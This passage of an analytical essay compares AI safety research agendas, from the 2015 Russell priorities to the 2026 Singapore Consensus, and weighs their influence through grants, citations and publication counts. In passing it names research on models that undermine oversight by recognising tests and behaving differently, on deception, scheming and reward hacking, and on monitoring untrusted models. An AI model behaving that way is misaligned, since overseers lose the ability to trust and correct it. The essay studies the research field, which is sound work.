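The 2016 list gave a student a first experiment on scalable oversight, the pole-balancing task. The convened texts state the same problem very differently.

In 2015, Russell and colleagues give the efficient use of human judgement part of one sentence. Under short-term control, they call for research on dividing tasks between people and computers, including on "applying human judgment efficiently to the highest-value decisions". They are thinking mainly of vehicles and weapons. A doctoral student could not start an experiment from this, because she would first have to design the whole project herself, choosing the system, the decisions, the source of human judgement and the measure of efficiency. The long-term section calls for "experimental investigation of simple systems" that try to acquire resources or entrench themselves, but it doesn't describe a specific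 experiment.

*The Singapore Consensus*, published in 2025, names the problem, listing "scalable and recursive oversight" among the priorities for controlling highly capable systems. Its chapter on developing systems asks how to use human feedback and demonstrations to build automated substitutes for human judges. A more specific passage, on risk assessment, recommends estimating how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. Its example is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research programme on nested oversight, in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. A student could certainly begin with that passage, but she would be working from the MIT programme it refers to.

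The 2026 agenda describes scalable oversight as research on techniques that may allow weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. Two common approaches are to give the weaker supervisor more computing resources and to have capable systems debate each other. The agenda lists three remaining tasks: making oversight reliable even when people make systematic errors, developing more effective debate protocols, and finding ways for people and trusted weaker models to monitor a stronger, untrusted model. It also identifies a gap that had become more pressing since 2025. Companies increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but nobody has verified that the overseers are trustworthy.

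This is much closer to a usable research topic. If the student picks debate protocols, she still has to choose a set of questions with known answers, the models that will argue, and the judge, and decide what would make one protocol more effective than another. The references would help her with all of this. With a good supervisor and some weeks of reading, she could probably design an experiment, whereas the 2016 list would have let her skip that stage.

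Some passages in the 2026 text are nearly as concrete as the problem lists. One concerns unlearning, which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. For models that anyone can download, the knowledge should also be hard to put back. According to the 2026 text, the best methods resist only several hundred steps of further training by someone trying to restore it. A student can test a new method against that number by applying it, retraining the model on the dangerous material, and counting the steps until the knowledge returns.

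The figure comes from work by Stephen Casper, who was a lead writer of the 2026 text. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Joshua Engels for the MIT programme, and he also contributed to that document. His MIT colleague Tegmark was one of its writing coordinators. These two cases are weak evidence that a convened text becomes specific where a participant has already done the experiments. The same may be true of small teams, whose members can leave out the subjects they don't work on.

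The 2026 text is also meant for funders, who may well prefer a topic to a specific experiment because applicants will propose the experiments. It would therefore be unfair to treat the student's difficulty simply as a failure of the text.

### What makes agreement easier

Researchers from different traditions often disagree about terms. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore includes a glossary and makes "no claims whatsoever" that its definitions are better than anyone else's. It notes that researchers define alignment in incompatible ways. Since nobody knows whether current systems have coherent goals or values, it settles for a working definition that few people would reject, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". But drafters who try to accommodate everyone's terms have less reason to coin new ones than the 2016 authors had.

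*The Singapore Consensus* also highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Risk thresholds are one example. Another, from 2026, is a shared filter that removes child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data, since no developer gains from including them. A third is hardware that can prove what a computer is being used for without exposing trade secrets. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities are harder to share because they could be sensitive.

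This emphasis makes sense for meetings that included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it risks favoring topics because they are easy to share, whether or not they would prevent much harm. Much of the 2026 text, though, goes beyond these areas and concerns work that a company could do alone.

Disagreement about the risks themselves is harder to handle with careful wording, and the convened texts use it as a reason for more research. In 2015, Russell and colleagues acknowledged that AI researchers differed widely on whether machines would surpass people in the foreseeable future. They argued that a modest investment in safety research would be justified even if the chance were small, just as people insure their homes against fire. They also quoted the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members were generally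 sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", or rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines, but still thought more research would be valuable. *The Singapore Consensus* took a similar approach to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. It reported that some experts found this implausible within several years and others found it likely, and concluded that the field needed better ways to assess the risk.

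The argument for including a topic is reasonable each time, but it only ever lengthens the list. Participants lose little by accepting someone else's subject and have good reason to object if their own is removed. These incentives probably explain the breadth of convened agendas better than any wish to be comprehensive.

The writers can still agree on strong claims. In 2026 they stated that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". They also warned that scalable oversight, one of their own priorities, could increase risk because developers could use it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

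### Agreement without a ranking

A critic could object that the participants agreed on these texts because nobody asked them to say what mattered less. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out that none of the existing overviews of technical safety research, including *The Singapore Consensus* and the paper by Anwar and colleagues, explicitly tries to rank its directions. They argue that without a ranking, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and current fashion.

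The published accounts of the Singapore process don't show that anyone proposed a ranking and met resistance, so the critic is guessing at a motive. Small teams don't always rank their problems either. Amodei and colleagues listed their five in no order of importance, though Hendrycks and colleagues rated theirs in an appendix. But a hundred participants from competing companies and countries would find it much harder to agree on ratings than four authors would, especially if those whose topics ranked lowest had to endorse the result.

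O'Brien and colleagues avoided that difficulty by asking researchers separately and anonymously. They drew up a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories, based largely on Anwar and colleagues' paper, and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers that the survey used as examples of the areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half of those who described their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits. Only one named a government as their main employer.

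Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Monitoring AI agents averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gives a score of 19.7.

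| Rank (of 76) | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
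| 5 | Tests for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 69 | Training on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training proceeds | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

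Practical testing and monitoring ranked high, while the mathematical theory of deep learning took the last three places. Tools that track what agents do ranked fourth, but the five techniques in the survey's "scalable oversight" category, including debate, ranked between 32nd and 69th. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong consensus. This advice fits their results only if they mean tools for monitoring agents. Both the survey's summary and convened texts that name scalable oversight as a priority obscure this kind of distinction.

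### How much the survey can bear

The first-place ranking is fragile because only three people rated that area's importance. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and its rank to third. The sixth-place ranking is more trustworthy because 16 people rated that area, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

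Researchers may also rate their own field generously. In the survey, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The survey presents this as a strong sign that funders have good opportunities, but it is weaker than it looks because the respondents had picked the categories themselves.

The ranking also depends on how tractability was defined. Controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, received one of the highest scores for importance but ranked 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. A government with a larger budget could sensibly put it near the top. The ranking therefore applies to one size of grant, and multiplying importance by tractability pushes down anything slow or expensive.

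Finally, 29 of the 105 areas have no rank because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The 2015 priorities gave privacy and ethics a prominent place, and a reader could easily mistake their absence from the ranking for a low score. A convened text can at least keep a subject on the list when few specialists in it take part.

### Urgency instead of rank

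The Singapore process partly answers the objection. Its 2026 agenda singles out three groups of research as critical because of what happened in the previous year.

One is preventing and withstanding misuse, after a steep rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks and fake sexual images. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which the writers estimate to be only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models. The third is testing and controlling models that undermine oversight, for instance by recognising a test and behaving differently during it. Each chapter opens with recent developments and the research they make more urgent. The writers suggest that improvements to tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months.

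This gives a funder more guidance than the 2025 text did, but it still does not rank the priorities. The three groups together draw on all four areas of the agenda, and the chapter on policy areas adds further priorities under each of its seven headings. A funder with $10 million would not learn whether to spend it on open-weight models or on better tests. Choosing by recent events also favours problems that have already caused visible harm. An incident is unlikely to make slow theoretical work urgent, even if that work matters a great deal in the long run.

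The 2026 writers come closest to setting priorities when they explain what is holding a subject back. On child safety, they judge the science to be comparatively mature and the main obstacle to be getting companies to adopt common standards. A funder could infer that another research grant may do less good there than elsewhere. They also consider it unclear how much practical value interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, adds over simpler methods.

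The survey and the 2026 text agree on much, including the importance of testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring agents. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both projects drew on Anwar and colleagues, and Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, whom O'Brien and colleagues thank for their help, also contributed to the 2025 consensus. The survey and the 2026 text differ on tests of how far AI can automate AI research. So few respondents rated this area that O'Brien and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. A little over a year later, the 2026 text included ways of measuring such automation among its priorities, because companies were by then using their own models to develop new ones.

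## What grant records show

The Singapore Consensus includes funders among its intended users. Grant records can help show whether funders use such documents, because a grant has a date, a sum, a recipient and usually a written proposal to compare with an earlier text. The best-documented case is the programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

### The money that followed Puerto Rico

The open letter probably deserves some credit for Elon Musk's $10 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk decided to donate after seeing how many prominent researchers had signed. He said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He mentioned who signed but not which research they wanted, so his remark is stronger evidence that the letter influenced him than that the attached priorities did. The institute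 also had an interest in crediting its own letter. Still, six authors speaking only for themselves would have found it hard to impress him in the same way.

The priorities reached researchers more directly. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that the institute published them alongside its call for proposals, so applicants could read them before writing. The call offered $6 million of Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy later added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams applied. The institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, though its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

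The winning projects were almost as varied as the priorities. Nick Bostrom's planned centre for AI policy was to receive $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Other grants went to research on the economics of automation, on robots that explain their decisions, and on human control of autonomous weapons. Heather Roff, who led the weapons project, had commented on the priorities, and Stuart Russell, who led another project, had helped draft them.

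Applicants knew what the funder wanted, so some match between the agenda and the grants was likely. The match reveals little about what the researchers would otherwise have done, as two of the grant abstracts show.

In its grant abstract, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites the priorities document and its call for research on systems that surpass people at most tasks. But the institute had already chosen its problems. In the same abstract, it promises to improve its existing toy models of corrigible agents and to "continue our preliminary efforts" on two other problems. The document may have helped the institute justify this work to reviewers.

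Another project was about program synthesis, in which a person gives a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. Its abstract presents this as research on "valid behavior", and validity was one of the four technical headings in the priorities. The abstract doesn't show whether the researchers found their problem through the document or looked for a heading that suited work they already planned.

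### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the programme after a year and a half. By the Future of Life Institute's count, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The paper count is little more than one per project, and the workshop count includes events that grantees only attended. More importantly, neither figure measures how much of the work depended on the programme.

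Open Philanthropy tried to answer that question by sorting many of the projects into groups:

| Group | Projects | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | no judgement given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | somewhat likely for at least some |
| People or organisations in the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources | 8 | somewhat likely, in a similar form |
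| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | no judgement given |

If no project belongs to two groups, the table covers 29 of the 37. Open Philanthropy explicitly judged only nine, about a quarter, to be both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. The true number could be higher, since the four best projects may also have depended on the money. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also left most of them unnamed to protect reputations, so others can't easily check the judgements.

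The effect of Open Philanthropy's own contribution is easier to isolate. About eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded these projects without its grant. By 2017 it was less sure, because the institute might have cut other grants to make room for some of them. It also thought its money had probably added little to the programme's wider effects, such as making safety research more respectable, because the programme would have gone ahead anyway.

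The review's most important finding for this comparison is that Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not say how many of the 37 it had in mind.

The programme's broad priorities and small grants probably both made relabelling more likely. The priorities were broad enough for researchers from many fields to find a heading for their existing work. Relabelling is harder with a narrower text such as the 2016 list, because it is easy to tell whether a researcher who promised to run its pole-balancing experiment has done so. Many of the programme's projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. That can extend a laboratory's existing project, but it is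 unlikely to persuade an established researcher to change subject.

Open Philanthropy was reviewing a programme it had helped to fund, and Future of Life Institute staff read the review before publication. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgements about individual projects, had helped draft the 2015 priorities and run the grants competition before joining Open Philanthropy. These ties would tend to make the review too kind, so its less flattering findings are more believable than its praise. Those findings include the worry about relabelling and the admission that Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, wasn't sure the programme had been worth his time.

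### The people behind the 2016 list

Three of the six people who wrote the 2016 list had some part in the programme.

Paul Christiano, who led one of the 37 projects, proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. He wrote that one difficulty was letting the operator exercise "meaningful oversight" of tasks too complicated for a person to understand without help. This is very close to the problem called scalable oversight in the 2016 list. The money raised after Puerto Rico therefore supported work on the problem before the small team named it. But Christiano seems to have brought the idea with him rather than taken it from the convened text, which mentioned the efficient use of human judgement in only part of a sentence.

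Jacob Steinhardt's name is on an $88,050 grant for a summer programme in applied rationality. Open Philanthropy says its money for the programme supported his workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, and that the workshop seemed to have helped build the field.

Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Four of the ten won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him, so he probably influenced what the programme funded.

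The programme may also have affected Amodei. Open Philanthropy thought its involvement might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but it was not confident of this. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications, so he saw what academics proposed when offered money for safety research. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn because the budgets were too small. The list that Amodei and his colleagues published the next year proposed experiments on modern learning systems, which would have helped to fill that gap. He may have noticed the gap while reading applications, but the reasons he gave Seth Baum concerned published work.

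On these records, the convened agenda deserves some credit for the existence of the 2016 list, but much less for its content. The Puerto Rico meeting and its grants gave several of the list's authors money, contacts and a reason to think about what safety research should look like, which may have made the list appear sooner. Nothing in the records suggests that the meeting supplied the five problems or the experiments. Amodei's place on the panel also came through Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority by March 2015 and did not convene the meeting.

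### How the open letter reached a government funder

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, is a harder test because it had no part in the Puerto Rico meeting. In August 2015, NSF's *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research* invited proposals on systems that recognise their own limits and predict their own breakdowns. Topics included measures of uncertainty, self-diagnosis and self-repair, all meant to ensure that systems "behave as intended".

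According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including language similar to that of the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. This account is consistent with the NSF invitation, which lists Munoz-Avila as one of its two contacts. Results from the institute's grantees cannot have prompted the invitation, which is dated 28 August, because most of the grantees were due to start by September 2015.

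The funder is reporting this second-hand and has a stake in the programme, but names the people involved and gives a reason for the contact. Few claims about the influence of either kind of document are as specific. The letter probably affected the wording of an official invitation.

The effect on research may have been small, though. The NSF stated that the invitation was "neither a special competition nor a new program", so proposals competed for the same budget as everything else submitted to an existing programme. The invitation mentions neither the letter nor the Future of Life Institute, and attributes the new emphasis to growing interest among researchers in the area.

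Russell's standing also mattered. Open Philanthropy learned that academics like him could influence government agencies' funding calls more than it had expected. He might have had the same success if he had put his name to a short problem list. Open Philanthropy also suggested that an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, might owe something to the interest around the grants, but it had no specific evidence for this.

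### The 2023 programme and the 2021 list

Eight years later, the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced $20 million in new funding over two years for research on the safety of systems with machine-learning components. The NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. The partners could observe the review of proposals, but the NSF made the awards.

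The call looks a good deal like the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues in some places and very different in others:

| | 2021 list | 2023 call |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | systems are "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings" | systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings" |
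| Ordinary testing | "pointwise", with limited coverage | "pointwise", with static coverage that gives limited assurance |
| Robustness | rare and extreme events, "unknown unknowns", attackers | extreme events, "unknown unknowns"; security against attackers excluded |
| Monitoring | unusual inputs, overconfidence, hidden functions | unusual behaviour, unjustified confidence, inspection of a model's internal logic |
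| Alignment | one of four areas | a brief mention of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" |
| Systemic safety | one of four areas | absent |
| Evidence required | none laid down | rigorous empirical evidence, mathematical proof, or both |

Shared topics are weak evidence of influence, since many researchers cared about robustness and monitoring before 2021. The phrase "unknown unknowns" is also weak evidence, because Thomas Dietterich had already used it to describe his 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. The opening sentence is stronger evidence because it makes the same three points as the 2021 abstract, in the same order and in nearly the same words. This suggests that someone who worked on the call had read the abstract or a text based on it. But the NSF's introduction and programme description cite no research agenda, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

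An announcement on the online forum LessWrong, *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, describes the call as the result of "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. The talks would then have begun in early 2022, not long after the 2021 list appeared. If someone close to the list took part, that would easily explain the shared sentence, but the call has no named author.

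The call also resembles the 2015 priorities. Applicants had to state a safety property precisely, identify the assumptions about the environment under which it holds, and provide techniques for establishing how far it holds. Russell and colleagues had described verification in much the same way. This similarity is weaker evidence than the shared sentence, because researchers who prove properties of software have long worked this way, but it does show that the programme did not simply fund the 2021 list. The programme also excluded a large part of that list by banning security research.

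### Who received the money

The first awards went to 11 projects and totalled $10.9 million, according to NSF. The average was nearly $1 million, compared with about $190,000 in the 2015 programme. The larger grants can pay for several students, so they are more likely to change what a laboratory does.

Some of the projects closely resemble suggestions in the 2021 list. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software against rare but realistic situations. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison planned to develop algorithms to detect data outside the usual distribution. Others worked on power systems, robots and safe reinforcement learning. The project at Harvard dealt with generative AI such as ChatGPT, but most of the 11 projects concerned machines that act in the physical world or methods for controlling them.

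In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised a workshop to bring the programme's researchers together with others who study AI safety. According to its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the funded investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical machinery. Control engineers already defined safety as keeping a system within a set of safe states. The NSF's money may have drawn them towards learning systems they would otherwise have ignored, or it may have paid for the next stage of work they were already doing. The award summaries don't show which, so relabelling is as hard to rule out here as in 2015.

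The workshop report traces the programme to the need for safe robots and other autonomous systems. Its 16 references do not include either problem list or the 2015 priorities, but they do include technical papers that Russell, Tegmark, Hendrycks and Carlini wrote with others. The participants evidently knew some of these people's research, but they did not need the agendas to explain their own work.

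Even so, some of the wording survived. The report describes safety as requiring systems that are robust to unexpected situations, and monitoring for "anomalous or unsafe behavior", in a sentence almost identical to one in the 2023 call. If the call borrowed from the 2021 list, a small team's division of the subject had reached a convened document after four years, through a government funder and without a citation. The report also criticizes research on attacks for concentrating on small mathematical changes to images and neglecting rain, fog and physical alterations. Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar criticism, but the participants could easily have reached the same view from their own experience.

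*Science of Safe AI* is a kind of convened agenda. Its four working groups discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyse it, and defend systems against attack. They invited specialists in learning theory and language models because the original investigators covered too little of modern AI. They also argued that safety suits publicly funded academic research because companies find it hard to make money from it. The NSF programme thus produced an agenda as well as results, much as the grants after Puerto Rico had supported people who later wrote one.

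### What newer funders draw on

In March 2025 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million AI safety programme with 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Terms from the 2016 list are easy to find in the funder's work. The projects named in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include "Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning" and one on making a model's reasoning easier to read "for Scalable Oversight". These look like researchers' own titles, which suggests that the terms had become ordinary technical vocabulary. They don't show that the list led anyone to the problem, and an applicant can relabel a project with a familiar term as easily as with a heading from a convened agenda.

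A research agenda from Schmidt Sciences covers problems such as distribution shift and the oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors. It explains misalignment by referring to work in machine learning, control theory, economics and contract law, some of it from the 1970s. A funder can evidently draw up an agenda from the research literature without relying on a consensus document.

The AI Safety Fund divides the subject differently, mostly by dangers or uses of AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, and gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. These topics resemble the concerns in the policy chapter of the 2026 Singapore text more than the five problems of 2016. But biological and cyber risks worried governments and companies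 long before that chapter was written, so the resemblance is not evidence that either influenced the other.

It is still unclear whether the Singapore Consensus has directed any money. Neither Schmidt Sciences' explanation of misalignment nor the Frontier Model Forum's list of topics mentions it, but this is very weak evidence against its influence. Schmidt Sciences had chosen its 27 projects before the first Singapore meeting. Funding calls from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's current name) or the UK government's AI Security Institute would be a better test, especially if they cited the Consensus as the reason for including a topic. A call from a Singaporean funder would be weaker evidence, because Singapore hosted the meetings and has an interest in its document being used.

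## Citations and publication studies

Citations cover far more researchers than grant records, which cover a few dozen teams, because anyone who writes a paper can cite a research agenda. But each citation reveals less than a grant record, because authors rarely explain why they cited something.

### Counting citations

Researchers have cited the 2016 list heavily, but reported totals range from about 2,100 to about 3,700. The higher figure came from Google Scholar in 2025. Google Scholar includes preprints, theses and other material that more selective indexes leave out. The reported totals don't allow a ranking of the 2015 priorities, the two problem lists and the Singapore Consensus by citations, because that would require figures from one index on one day.

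Citation counts can be wrong even within a single index. The 2015 priorities appeared as an attachment to the open letter, as a magazine article and later as a preprint, so an index may split their citations between several records. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of conference papers, dates the 2021 list to 2022. The Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* can both appear as "Bengio et al., 2025", so it is easy to credit one with the other's citations.

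Citation totals also need correcting for a document's age and for the growth of the field. One way is to divide a document's citations in a given year by the number of safety papers from that year. Silva counted 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, excluding doubtful cases. A first pass that included them put safety papers' share of all papers 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, which implies at least 140 safety papers in 2020 and 1,600 in 2025.

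Suppose a document received 300 citations in 2020 and 600 in 2025. These figures are invented, but the correction works the same way with real ones.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations (invented) | 300 | 600 |
| Safety papers, strict count | 34 | 1,282 |
| Citations per safety paper, strict count | 8.8 | 0.47 |
| Safety papers, looser count | about 140 | about 1,600 |
| Citations per safety paper, looser count | 2.1 | 0.38 |

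The document's citations double, but its citations per safety paper fall by 95% on the strict count and 82% on the looser one. Papers outside the ten conferences also cite the document, so this ratio can exceed one. It is therefore not a share of the field and is useful only for comparing years or documents.

The same numbers suggest that a head start matters less than one might expect. Silva found 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and 59% of them appeared in 2025 alone. A document from late 2024 could in principle have reached more papers in that one year than the 2016 list did in the previous five. The Singapore Consensus mostly came too late to benefit from this growth, because it was published in May 2025, when authors had already submitted many of that year's papers. Papers from 2026 and 2027 will be a fairer test.

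### What authors use a citation for

A citation index counts every citation of an agenda equally, whether the researcher took her problem from it, needed a definition, or cited it as a courtesy in an opening paragraph.

A sample of seven citations shows their range. One comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics.

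| Citing work | Document cited | What the authors used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and Dobbe | 2016 list | three problems, which they compared with real failures |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 2016 list | finding laboratories and researchers whose papers to collect |
| Silva | 2021 list | an example of a wider definition of safety |
| Singapore Conference on AI | 2021 list | material for a new agenda |
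| Silva | Singapore Consensus | a definition of safety and a set of subfields |
| ARCHES | 2015 priorities | a broad heading for its own research directions |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grant abstract | 2015 priorities | support for work it had already begun |

Only Raji and Dobbe took research problems from a document, and they did so to criticise those problems. Both uses of the 2015 priorities are loose. But the sample isn't random, and surveys, agendas and grant proposals have more reason than experimental papers to discuss an agenda as a whole, so papers outside the sample probably borrow problems more often.

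Citations can also understate influence. Silva's study classifies 113 papers under the subfield of scalable oversight, but it doesn't cite the 2016 list that helped establish that name. Sociologists of science call this "obliteration by incorporation", which happens when an idea becomes so familiar that authors stop citing its source. It probably affects the 2016 list more than the convened agendas.

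### Where the Singapore texts got their material

In 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI named the *International AI Safety Report* and thirteen "research prioritisation frameworks" as its main sources. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote three of the frameworks, and two came from government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The other eight were papers and surveys by researchers, including Anwar and colleagues' paper and the 2021 list. Most of the thirteen dated from 2023 or later, so the 2021 list had lasted unusually well.

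The UK document set out priority research areas for the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, a grant programme. These priorities fed into the Consensus before it could influence any funder. If a later British call for proposals resembled the Consensus, the resemblance might therefore come from the institute's own earlier priorities.

The 2016 list is not one of the thirteen, and the references in the 2025 text have no entry for it under Amodei. They do include the MIT research on scalable oversight and a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems, which Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote with Geoffrey Irving. The drafters evidently knew later work on one of the list's problems. If the list influenced them, it was probably mainly through that work, and a count of direct citations would miss that influence.

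The references also link convened meetings, since they include a survey of safety research that Richard Mallah, who had helped with the 2015 priorities, prepared for a 2017 Future of Life Institute meeting. They also include "Systemic safety", a chapter from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. One of the four areas in the 2021 list has the same name, so the small team's term had reached both teaching material and the convened agenda's references.

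As far as can be traced, then, the convened meeting borrowed from the small team. It is unclear how much, because the 2021 list was one of fourteen named sources and the drafters don't explain what they took from each. Hendrycks also contributed to the Consensus in person and could have made the same suggestions without writing the list. Both documents organise research around defence in depth, but the Singapore drafters credit that structure to the *International AI Safety Report*.

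Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who updated the Consensus, also mention "recent research prioritisation frameworks" but no longer name them. A researcher who takes a priority from the 2026 text may cite only that text, even if the priority came from the 2021 list. Citation counts therefore tend to favour the latest synthesis. The same effect could earlier have favoured a small-team list over a convened agenda, since readers of the 2016 list had no need to cite the 2015 letter and priorities behind it.

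### How quickly the field grew

Two publication studies describe the research that these documents were meant to influence. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, following citations from 11 influential papers to others. After reading the papers, they kept 383 that were motivated by safety and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

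Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had increased since 2016, and they attribute the growth partly to the spread of deep learning. Amodei and colleagues, who published their problem list in 2016, were also responding to recent advances in neural networks, so the list and the growth probably had a common cause.

Silva's count is larger and more recent. It covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model screened each title and abstract and flagged 3,172 papers that might be about safety. A related model then kept the 2,182 for which safety was at least as important as any other aim.

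| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers rose about 13-fold. That figure depends heavily on the second pass. On the looser count, the share rose from at least 2% to about 8%, which is closer to fourfold.

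Silva tested the second pass by repeating it on a sample with a model from another developer. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. In 34 cases where the models disagreed, a human reader sided with the original model 29 times, which is a good reason to prefer the strict count. Safety research clearly grew on either count, but a claim that it grew 13-fold should mention these test results.

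The timing doesn't fit any of the documents well. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers more than tripled. By then the 2016 list was seven years old, the 2021 list was two years old, and the Singapore Consensus did not yet exist. Silva notes that other accounts place the institutional rise of AI safety in 2023. Chatbots had just come into wide use, which gave researchers new systems to study. The earlier documents may still have helped by preparing people to supervise the newcomers, but the publication counts can't show that.

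Both studies miss some of the most relevant work. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. The 2025 review included few preprints and no discussions from online forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers publish first. Neither study would detect a document's effect there, even a large one.

### Comparing topics with requests

If a document directed research, the topics it called for should have grown more than similar topics it left out. Silva's figures allow a rough comparison. Red-teaming, one of the largest topics, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

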